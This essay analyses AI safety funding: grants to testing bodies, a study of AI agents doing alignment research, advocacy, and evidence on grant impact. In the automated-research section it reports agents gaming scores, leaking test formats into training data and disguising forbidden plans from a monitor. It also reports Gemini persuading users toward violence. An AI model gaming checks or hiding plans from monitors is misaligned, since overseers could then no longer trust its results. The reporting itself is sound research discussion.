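Governments are gaining powers to test AI systems faster than they are hiring people who know how to do it. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) argues that the British, American and European testing bodies need outside expertise to carry out even their basic duties. The organization, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, made five grants to address this shortage and to protect the institutions that use the tests.

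| Recipient | Grant | Work |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | coordination among about 130 organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | a six-month task force on manipulation for the EU AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | polling and press work in defence of Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | a public dashboard of test results |

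FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The European office needed similar tests before August 2, 2026, when it was due to gain enforcement powers. Some of this work is cheap, as the EvalEval grant shows. The same model can get different scores on the same test because evaluators do not record how they ran it. The coalition's common data format, which the American testing body has adopted, addresses this problem.

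The grants total $1.16 million, including $200,000 that members of the Founders Pledge community gave directly. Donors would have to spend more than 800 times as much to reach $1 billion. They would spend $300 million a year if they paid for $100 million of outside help for each of the three public bodies. The draft American bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that same $100 million. Nonprofits such as FAR.AI could do the work, but officials would have to supervise it, and in Britain and the United States the testing depends largely on the labs' cooperation.

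Governments might also cut their own budgets if donors keep filling the gaps. A regulator would be in an awkward position if its evidence about Anthropic came from testers paid by Anthropic's shareholders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* suggests that the $500,000 already granted was small beside FAR.AI's other funding. The money probably affected which tests FAR.AI did first more than how many people it employed.

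### Research by AI systems

If AI systems could do safety research, money could buy research directly, and the shortage of people would matter less. The best test of this idea so far comes largely from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in existing models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

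For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to an automated monitor for approval. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

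The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect performance a method closed. If a model answered honestly 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80, 40 and 0 per cent of the gap on three tests would score zero rather than the ordinary average of 40 per cent, so agents had to improve the model's results on every test. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

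The agents improved all ten scores. For every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised that version's score in a behavioural audit to 65 per cent. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 per cent.

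Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. The researchers accept that this is not a direct comparison. A fairer test would give the people several days, computing power and a chance to learn from failure. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

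An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. At $4 an hour, $1 billion would keep about 28,500 agents running all year. Training all 1,601 methods in the study for half an hour each would have taken about 800 hours on one chip, or $2,400 at the rental price assumed above.

Human checking would cost much more than the agents. A search for one fault uses at most 240 agent-hours, or $960. If a researcher paid $150 an hour then spends a 40-hour week examining the winning method, the check costs $6,000. At those rates, and ignoring chip rental, $1 billion a year would pay for about 144,000 searches and their checks. This would require about 3,200 full-time checkers, more than three times the number of people now working on AI safety outside the labs and government.

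Donors could also pay for automated checking, which the study used. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had copied a test's format into the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. But the researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and nobody knows how many successful attempts the monitor missed.

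The agents could also improve only what existing tests measured, and people had to choose and validate those tests. Chen and colleagues cite a warning by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and others that automated researchers can be dangerous where human judgement is unreliable, because people may not notice their mistakes. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, works on alignment, where human judgement is unreliable on many of the hardest questions.

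Outside groups could repeat most of the study, since it used small models that anyone can download and agents that anyone can pay to use. They would need Anthropic's permission to repeat the work on the unreleased Opus checkpoint. Much of the money would also go to the labs for the use of their models, even though the programme is meant to make safety research independent of them. One start-up tried to build a platform for automated safety research and failed, according to its founder, because it attempted too much with too few resources. A well-funded nonprofit might do better, but for now the most useful things it could fund would be new tests and people to check the results.

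### Would advocacy be a better use of the money?

Some people in the field think donors with billions to spend should look beyond research. An entrant in an essay contest about the OpenAI Foundation's money argued that research cannot absorb billions because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. The entrant thought films, advertising, lobbying and election campaigns could absorb the money at once, because those industries already have the staff and know how to reach the public. The entrant also argued that safety research achieves little if companies can ignore it, that alignment research cannot stop an army from misusing a system that works as designed, and that only legislation could address both problems.

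The essay's strongest argument is that this work is neglected. It put the AI industry's federal lobbying at $105 million in 2025, compared with $310,000 for the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Most Americans tell pollsters they favour safety rules, but few treat the subject as a priority. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, 24 per cent of voters named AI as an important issue, compared with 84 per cent for the cost of living. A well-reviewed documentary about AI opened in 786 American cinemas and took $713,480, which suggests it sold about 64,000 tickets. By contrast, the essay said, *The Social Dilemma* reached 100 million households through Netflix. The difference suggests that distribution matters, though two films are weak evidence.

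The same figures give less support to the claim about billions. Besides lobbying, the essay listed $125 million held by Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund, and $65 million that Meta was spending on state elections. Matching all three would cost about $295 million. To reach a billion, donors would have to fund something like Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which cost $1.1 billion, or several films with the budget of *Barbie*. They could certainly spend that much, but it is unclear whether the last few hundred million dollars would change any laws.

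American tax law also prevents donors from moving money freely between research and politics. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are tax-deductible, but the charity may not support candidates and may do only limited lobbying. Under the formula that many charities choose, the share of spending allowed for lobbying falls as the charity grows, up to a limit of $1 million a year, which a charity reaches with a budget of $17 million. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without such a limit and take some part in elections, but its donors get no deduction. If the deduction is worth 35 cents per dollar, a donor willing to give up $65 million can provide $100 million for research or $65 million for lobbying.

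Money already in a charity or a donor-advised fund cannot pay for election campaigns, and little of it can pay for lobbying. The OpenAI Foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity, and Anthropic has ruled out political spending from its Public Benefit Fund. Politics therefore cannot absorb much of the largest new fortunes. Charities can pay for films and general education, provided these do not urge people to support a particular bill or candidate. Each donor may give a candidate only $7,000, so the total from direct gifts depends on the number of donors. A thousand engineers could together give one candidate $7 million, a thousand times what a single billionaire could give.

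Advertising also becomes less effective as a campaign grows. If each $10 million reaches 30 per cent of the people who have not yet seen the message, the first $10 million reaches 30 per cent of the public, but the fifth adds only 7 per cent. Opponents can also respond. OpenAI alone was raising $20 billion in December 2026, nearly 70 times the essay's figure for the industry's political spending.

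Zvi Mowshowitz's *Giving Tuesday* (2026) reproduces Coefficient's estimate of the value of repealing the Jones Act, an American law that restricts shipping between domestic ports. At its global health threshold, Coefficient would pay $1.7 million for a 1 per cent chance of repealing the act ten years early, which implies that certain repeal would be worth $170 million. A law that prevented an AI catastrophe would be worth far more, but a donor would still have to estimate how much the campaign improved the law's chances of passing, and campaigners have been trying to repeal the Jones Act for a century.

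Political spending can also provoke attacks on the donors' other work. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* criticised Coefficient in 2026 over criminal justice grants that it says it stopped making in 2021. The article was not about AI, but it shows that a funder can be criticised for political grants years after making them. A research group or public testing body that needs support from both parties could suffer because it shares a donor with a campaign. The essay's answer was that campaigns should name their donors and work with parents, workers and others who already have complaints about AI. That would help against accusations of secrecy, but not against opposition to the policy itself.

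Lawmakers also need technical work to base their laws on. The European office had a legal mandate to enforce safety standards before it had the tests it needed. Founders Pledge warns that without good tests, legal mandates "produce the appearance of safety rather than the substance". Google's changes to Gemini show that research can sometimes influence a company without a law, although public embarrassment may have helped.

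Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the major donors Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz already support policy advocacy and even lobbying. Tuna thinks that earlier, more thoughtful regulation could have prevented the nuclear accidents that later led to much harsher rules in the United States. Safety groups have spent so little on politics that tens of millions of dollars in additional 501(c)(4) funding could be among the best grants available, but that doesn't mean advocacy could replace research at a billion dollars a year.

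### Plentiful money and polished applications

Fast growth also makes it harder to choose good projects. Several people writing about the expected donations warn that when money is abundant, funders will favour polished applications and familiar organisations over good work. A busy assessor can judge a clear proposal from a well-known institution more quickly than an unusual idea from a stranger. Once one funder has backed a project, others feel safer backing it too.

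The share of grants that go to good projects can fall even if assessors are as good at their jobs as before. If 20 of 100 applicants are good, and an assessor accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the others, two-thirds of the grants go to good projects. If publicity about the money then attracts 400 more applicants, of whom 20 are good, the same assessor's share of good grants falls to 41 per cent. If better writing also leads the assessor to accept weak applicants twice as often, it falls to 26 per cent.

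AI systems make it easy to produce good writing. Tailwind automatically filters out submissions that its software identifies as AI-generated, which saves time but may exclude a capable founder who used AI to improve their English. Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund already have too little time. Mowshowitz says he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb, even though he worked well beyond the required hours.

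Funders can reduce the problem by reviewing applicants' past work, paying them for short trials and releasing larger sums only after seeing results. They can also publish their reasons and revisit grants that failed. This takes assessors' time, so a funder trying to spend a billion dollars quickly will be tempted to skip it.

### Spending now or holding money

People who want donors to spend now usually expect transformative AI within a few years. Coefficient's head of AI grantmaking expects it sooner than before, largely because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, and the labs' revenue growth. New organisations take years to earn the trust of labs and governments, so a grant in 2029 may be too late to build one that matters. Early donors also influence which organisations exist for larger donors to expand later.

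Donors who would rather hold their money generally expect transformative AI to arrive later. If it is 15 or 20 years away, the field can train managers and improve its tests before spending most of the money, and automated research may become much cheaper and more reliable. It would then be sensible to hold the forecast backlog as a reserve.

Suppose a dollar spent this year does 3 units of good, while a dollar held until 2030, when the field is better prepared, does 5 units, or none if transformative AI arrives before then. Waiting is better only if the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2030 is above 60 per cent. Two funders who accept these figures would therefore disagree about whether to wait if one put that chance at 90 per cent and the other at 30 per cent.

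The two sides disagree less once we account for the best grants doing more good than the rest. Suppose the first $400 million spent this year does 6 units of good per dollar and the next $600 million does only 2. Even the patient donor should then spend the $400 million now, because a dollar saved for later does at most 5 units. A donor who thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI by 2030 expects a saved dollar to do 2.5 units, and would hold back the other $600 million. Only a donor who expects transformative AI very soon would spend the full $1 billion this year.

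Some donors cannot spend their money yet. An Anthropic employee whose shares are still locked up could borrow against them or arrange a swap, in which another donor gives to AI safety now and the employee later gives the same amount to that donor's preferred cause. Both arrangements depend on the shares keeping their value.

For his discussion of grantmaking, Austin Chen asked people in the field how likely it was that the leading labs' valuations or revenues would fall by about 80 per cent within two years. One answered that Claude had estimated 10 per cent and that they would have guessed higher. Another suggested that such a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be much less useful if AI had stalled. That may be true of urgent research on the most dangerous systems, but the organisations that donors are now encouraging to expand would still have salaries to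 pay. A cash reserve covering two years of those salaries would protect these organisations without requiring donors to hold back the rest of their money.

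## What an extra grant achieves: the evidence

A donor deciding whether to spend now or wait has to estimate how much good the next grant would do. Evidence about past grants can help answer three questions: whether the funded work succeeded, whether it would have happened anyway, and what one more dollar would add today. Suppose a $1 million grant pays a team to build a test of AI systems' hacking skills, and every lab adopts it. The work succeeded, but if another team would have built an equally good test nine months later, the grant added nine months of better testing. Another $1 million might only add tasks to a test that already works, or might pay for a replacement that the labs badly need.

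Most of what funders publish shows only that the work succeeded. Redwood's part in the Hugging Face investigation and the careers of MATS alumni are evidence of this kind.

### Two to five times as much good

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving told prospective donors that it could typically recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It argued that Good Ventures turns down some excellent opportunities, that many grantees need a wider range of donors, that independent funders can make good bets that Coefficient misses, and that the whole field has too little money. It estimated that donors gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change in 2023 as they gave to AI safety in 2024.

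The climate comparison does little to support the multiple. If the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' marginal grant is also worth more, so the multiple might not change.

The claim is also less striking than it sounds, because the baseline is Good Ventures' weakest grant. In the earlier example of a falling curve, a funder's grants average 4.1 units of good per dollar and the next dollar would do 1.5, so an average grant is already 2.7 times as good as the marginal one. An outside donor achieves that multiple only by funding something Good Ventures would have left unfunded. Otherwise the donor's money frees Good Ventures to make one more marginal grant, and the multiple is 1.

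The multiple therefore depends heavily on the areas Good Ventures excludes and on the limits grantees set on money from one donor. Coefficient says these limits can create an implicit match, in which a dollar from someone else lets the grantee accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar on something else, so the match adds only the difference in value between the two uses. If the dollar would have done 1 unit of good elsewhere, and the grantee does *v* units with each extra dollar, the outside dollar achieves *v* + (*v* − 1), or 2*v* − 1.

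The match adds nothing when *v* is 1. The outside dollar achieves 2 units when *v* is 1.5 and 5 units when *v* is 3, so Coefficient's whole range would follow if the matched grantees were 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant. But Coefficient gave no calculation, so its figure is an internal judgement by an organisation that wants donors to take its advice.

A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund made a similar judgement before Coefficient's big expansion. He estimated that organisations in the areas Good Ventures had left faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others. Where Good Ventures was still giving, he thought another donor could do only somewhat better than Good Ventures. His estimates are lower than Coefficient's, but they support the view that the areas Good Ventures had left offered unusually good opportunities.

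It is less clear that the multiple still held in 2026, when Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion. If Good Ventures now accepts weaker grants, the multiple rises even though outside donors' opportunities have not improved. For example, a project that does 3 units of good per dollar is 3 times as good as a marginal Good Ventures grant that does 1 unit, and 6 times as good as one that does 0.5.

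Other donors have also had time to fill the gaps. Manifund's figures imply that funders other than Coefficient gave about $160 million in 2025 and would give about $850 million in 2026. Coefficient was advising just over 20 individual donors to AI safety in October 2025, whereas *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* refers to dozens of other AI safety funders in 2026. The post also says that many critical gaps had drawn no good applications. A donor can't fill those gaps until someone is ready to do the work.

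A single multiple for all outside donors now makes little sense. A retired couple with no ties to an AI company can give to METR, which refuses money from lab employees. If they pay little tax, they also lose little by giving to a 501(c)(4) organisation. A multiple of 2 or more is still plausible for them. But an Anthropic engineer who supports a research group that Coefficient already funds generously may achieve little more than Good Ventures' next grant would. The engineer's gift also diversifies the group's income less if, as Chen suspects, the field's main donors are already heavily exposed to AI.

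### Cybench and Epoch AI

Coefficient backs its appeal to donors with a list of successes from ten years of grants. One is Cybench, a set of tasks for measuring AI models' hacking ability, which Percy Liang of Stanford University created with Coefficient's support. Coefficient says developers now regularly use Cybench when they check new models before release.

Cybench might well have existed without Coefficient. Labs and governments needed a test of this kind, and a Stanford professor had a reasonable chance of finding another funder. The grant most likely made a good test available sooner. That could still be worth a lot, because models improve quickly and a test is useful only until they can solve nearly all of it. If a test will stop being useful two years from now, a grant that gets it released today instead of in six months gives labs 24 months of use instead of 18.

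Adoption also matters only if the results change what someone does. If a lab would have released the same model with the same safeguards whatever its score, people learned more about the danger from the test, but the test did not reduce it. Another grant for hacking tests would be worth less than the first while Cybench still worked well, and might be worth more once it no longer did. Cybench's success is mainly evidence that Liang's team could build a useful test.

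Epoch AI has a better claim to counterfactual impact. It publishes statistics on AI progress, and Coefficient argues that companies often have little commercial reason to produce such data. Major newspapers, the British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited Epoch, and Kevin Roose of The New York Times gave it an award in 2024. This recognition shows that people use and trust Epoch's work, but not which decisions the work changed.

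The nearest substitute on Coefficient's list is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors. Coefficient funds it too, which makes it hard to assign credit. Suppose each organisation produces 10 units of useful information and, if one closed, the other would expand to replace 5 of the lost units. The public would lose 5 units if either one closed, but all 20 if both did. A funder that assessed each grant separately and added the results would find a total impact of only 10.

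Most of the praise for Epoch also concerns a much smaller organisation than the one donors now fund. The value of its latest grant depends on what the additional staff discover.

Coefficient chose these examples to persuade donors, so the list leaves out failures. Berger has said that disappointing results from earlier technical grants are part of why that programme grew slowly. To estimate what an average grant achieved, a donor would need to know how many grants disappointed and how much those grants cost.

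### What small grants look like near the funding bar

The Long-Term Future Fund tried to show donors what their next dollar would buy instead of describing its best past grants. It explained in August 2023 that its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average score exceeded a threshold. Staff ranked six months of applications by score and added up the cost of funding them from the top down. They then wrote fictional example grants by blending real applications that the fund could newly afford at each level of fundraising.

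| Raised in six months | Threshold | A grant that the extra money would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | not stated | $55,000 for a recommended computer science graduate to look for new ways that models fail |
| $1m | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine-learning researcher to develop a new way of interpreting models |
| $5m | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a series of blog posts into Spanish |
| $7.5m | 2.0 | $85,000 for a graduate to move into agent foundations, after an earlier training grant had no substantial results |
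| $10m | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers do not think matters much |

These figures give a rough idea of how much more money small grants could absorb as the funding threshold falls. Lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0 would have let the fund use another $2.5 million in six months. With $10 million, the fund might have preferred to look for projects of its own rather than fund lower-ranked ones. It ruled out funding anything it expected to do more harm than good, however much it raised.

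The curve ranks the grants but does not show how quickly their value falls. Managers scored applications mainly to decide whether they cleared the threshold, so a grant that scored 4 is not necessarily twice as good as one that scored 2. The fund also assumed that extra money would not attract better applicants.

Open Philanthropy was adding $2 to every dollar that others gave the fund. The fund advised donors to give elsewhere if another organisation's marginal work was better than its own by a factor of between 1 and 3, depending on what they thought the matching $2 would otherwise have achieved. The factor is 3 for a donor who thinks it would have done nothing, and 1 for a donor who thinks it would have done just as much good somewhere else.

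In a follow-up, the Long-Term Future Fund described the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of money, basing each description on one to three real cases. A later post lists nine lightly disguised grants that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, ranging from $6,000 to $175,000 and totaling $566,000.

Some of the descriptions help in judging what an extra grant would change. One applicant wanted $25,000 to finish a book on AI governance after other funders had paid for the earlier sections. The book would probably have appeared anyway, but perhaps later. The $6,000 would have paid someone with a full-time job in industry to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable computer programs. The largest grant, for three years of a doctorate, might have replaced money from a university.

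Spending $1 billion would take about 16,000 grants of the average size of these nine. The nine provide little evidence about what the next $20 million grant to an established organisation would achieve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund once gave evidence about larger sums by naming the organisations that would have received more if it had allocated another $5 million or $10 million. But its recommenders had thought less carefully about those choices than about the grants they made.

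The Long-Term Future Fund's descriptions also cover grants only up to the funding decision. One reader asked how the fund judged the results of independent researchers and training grants, and what it regretted not funding. A good answer would require following rejected applicants as well as successful ones. The surveys of MATS alumni cover only people who were admitted. None of this evidence comes from a controlled study comparing people who received money with similar people who did not.

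### Applicants just above and below the line

Economists have studied grants in other sciences by comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. If a funder ranks 50 proposals and can pay for ten, the tenth and the eleventh are probably about equally good. Any large difference in their later results is then likely to come from the grant. In the simplest version of this method, called regression discontinuity,

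*Y*ᵢ = α + τ*W*ᵢ + β*R*ᵢ + εᵢ,

where *Y*ᵢ is applicant *i*'s later result, *W*ᵢ is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, *R*ᵢ is the applicant's distance from the cutoff, and εᵢ covers everything else. The term β*R*ᵢ allows for the fact that higher-ranked applicants tend to do better anyway. The grant's estimated effect is τ, the sudden jump in results at the cutoff.

*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019) applied this method to more than 4,500 small energy firms that sought research grants between 1995 and 2013. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 winners. Officials ranked the firms without knowing how many would win, so they could not deliberately place a favourite just above the cutoff. Winners of a first grant, worth up to $150,000, could apply for a second of up to $1 million.

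| Estimated effect on | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | +250% | +100% |
| Employees | +19% | no significant effect |
| Payroll | +29% | no significant effect |
| Revenue | +15% | no significant effect |
| Average wages | +11% | no significant effect |

For the average firm in each group, these percentages imply about one extra citation-weighted patent for every $5,000 of first grants and one for every $50,000 of second grants. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the larger second grant. Too few firms competed for that grant for Howell to compare near-winners with near-losers, so Howell compared all winners with all losers, and the winners may have been better firms to begin with. The effect of a first grant on patents also fell by 20 per cent with each award a firm had already won.

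Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) found that a first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 to 19 per cent, so on average the grants did not simply replace private money. But awards to larger firms that won repeatedly seem to have displaced private investment, according to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, her NBER summary of this and later research.

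The results for the main NIH grant look much less encouraging. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared successful and unsuccessful applications from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. Many rejected scientists probably found money elsewhere, so the study often compared one funded scientist with another. It can show that a particular grant made little difference, but not that biomedical research would be almost unchanged without funding.

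The two sets of results suggest that a grant does most for people with few other sources of funding. A new safety team without a backer roughly resembles Howell's young firms, while METR, which has many backers, is closer to the scientist who can find another funder. If the pattern holds for AI safety, first grants to new teams would achieve more per dollar than further grants to well-funded ones, though a funder short of staff would find it harder to act on this.

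Howell and colleagues also compared two kinds of US Air Force competition. In conventional competitions, the Air Force asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, while in open ones firms could propose anything it might need. According to the NBER summary, winning an open competition made a firm more likely to see the military adopt its technology, to raise venture capital and to produce patents, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on any of these.

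This is a mild warning for Coefficient as it moves from open calls to planning new organisations itself. But its plans for them are much less specific than a request for a particular paint, and the founder it recruits can change them.

### A cutoff study for AI safety

The Long-Term Future Fund's records could support a similar study. In the year to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263, and its scores were most precise near the threshold. It raised that threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 the next summer. An application that scored 2.3 would have been funded in October 2022 but rejected in December.

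A researcher could take all the applicants who scored close to the funding threshold and check that those who won grants had similar qualifications to those who didn't. Three years later, the researcher would record where each person worked, what they had produced and who had paid them. Experts could rate the work without knowing who had won a grant.

Suppose 55 per cent of the winners and 45 per cent of the losers later work on AI safety, and 40 per cent of the losers found another funder. Winning raised the share in the field by 10 percentage points and the share with any funding by only 60 points, from 40 to 100 per cent. If money helps equally whoever provides it, being funded raises the share in the field by 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 points.

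A study with 100 people on each side of the threshold would probably miss a difference of 10 points, because it could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 people on each side.

The Alignment Project's 60 winners and 41 unsuccessful shortlisted applicants would also be too few to reveal a small effect. If such researchers average 14 papers in five years, with a standard deviation of 10, comparing the two groups could reliably detect only an effect of about six papers or more, whereas Jacob and Lefgren found an effect of one.

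Saygitov (2014), in *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, studied a similarly small group of applicants to two Russian medical research competitions, in which 24 of 149 junior applicants and 22 of 41 more senior ones won grants. He therefore also drew on similar studies from other countries. AI safety funders could pool data on their applicants too, if they kept comparable scores and shared records of the people they rejected.

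The way the grants were decided would be a problem even for a large study. Unlike Howell's officials, the fund's managers knew the threshold when they scored applications, so a manager could give a favourite just enough points to pass. The threshold also rose in the month FTX collapsed, when rejected applicants lost other possible funders too.

In such a small field, giving one applicant a grant can also affect those who were turned down. If the grant helps its winner take the only vacancy from an equally good rival, the study will show one success and one failure, even though the field has no more people than it would have had without the grant. Howell found no sign that energy firms that won grants harmed those that didn't, but those firms were competing in a much larger market.

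Cutoff studies can't be used for the biggest grants. Nobody narrowly missed getting Coefficient's grant to Resolution, and when Coefficient recruits a founder directly, there is no rejected applicant to compare them with. As more of the money goes to such grants, cutoff studies will cover a smaller share of it.

The results of a cutoff study would also apply only to grants near the cutoff. Funders could use them to judge a slightly larger budget, but would learn little about a budget ten times as large or about the best grants, which may do most of the good.

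The hardest problem is deciding what to measure, since AI safety has no accepted unit of benefit. Papers, jobs and adoption by labs are easier to count, but a much-cited paper may have no effect on safety, and one good warning to a government may matter more than a dozen papers. The evidence also comes late, since a three-year follow-up of grants made in 2026 would be ready in 2029, after the period that most worries Coefficient's leaders.

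A fund could avoid the problem with scoring by drawing lots among applicants near the threshold. It would lose little, since its managers can hardly tell these applicants apart. Howell writes that grant programme managers usually dislike experiments, but this lottery would not affect the obviously strong and weak applications.

### Would the labs have paid for it?

Extra grants may partly replace safety work that the labs would have done themselves. Suppose donors spend $10 million on testing that a lab would otherwise have spent $6 million on. Total spending on safety work rises by only $4 million, and the lab has $6 million more for other things, including more capable models.

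Companies are most likely to fund research without a grant when they need it for commercial or legal reasons, such as making models reliable or stopping them from giving obviously harmful answers. A lab that sells a model to banks will try to stop it inventing figures whether or not a charity studies the problem. The lab is much less likely to pay for an investigation of its own misleading safety claims, or for theoretical work that has no use in its products.

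Outside work can also prompt a lab to do more, as FAR.AI's findings about Gemini did at Google. In that case the outside money added to the company's effort, although Google might have found the problem later on its own.

Who pays can also affect who benefits from the results. The NBER summary describes research on 22 American universities by Howell, Tania Babina and colleagues. When federal funding fell, affected researchers published less and became about half as likely to found a high-technology company, but twice as likely to be named as inventors on patents. This was partly because they shifted to private funders, who tended to keep control of the results. The study was not about AI, but it suggests that a charity's grant can have value even when a lab would have paid for research on the same topic, if the grantee publishes what the lab would have kept private.

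### Could the money make AI more dangerous?

Safety research can also speed up the technology it is meant to control. Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research. The technique uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into AI.

Grants can do the same by supporting organisations that later change, as Tuna and Moskovitz's 2017 grant to OpenAI may have done. According to Forbes India, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz backed OpenAI and Anthropic before it was obvious that the labs would make money. If so, the money probably had more effect then, good or bad, than the same amount would now. Other kinds of grant carry similar but smaller risks. A public test gives developers a score to improve, statistics on AI progress help investors as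 well as regulators, and some trainees go on to build more capable models.

One reply is that these effects are small compared with the labs' own efforts. Tuna says hundreds of billions of dollars are going into making AI more capable, so a few million more will rarely matter. MATS estimates that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. Eight people add 0.7 per cent to a safety field of 1,100, while one person adds 0.005 per cent to the capabilities field if 20,000 people work in it.

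However, headcounts are a weak answer to the ChatGPT example, because one widely useful idea can matter more than the work of thousands of ordinary researchers. A stronger reply is that someone else would probably have found the idea soon, since it was commercially valuable. If so, the grant is responsible only for the harm and the safety benefits of the idea arriving earlier.

Funders can reduce the danger by preferring work that helps people control or inspect a model without making it more capable, such as protection against theft or Redwood's research on AI control. They can also ask grantees to withhold results that would mainly help developers build stronger systems. But private results are less useful to other safety researchers and to governments, and one of the main reasons for paying outside groups to do research that a lab might also fund is that they can publish what the lab would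 keep to itself.
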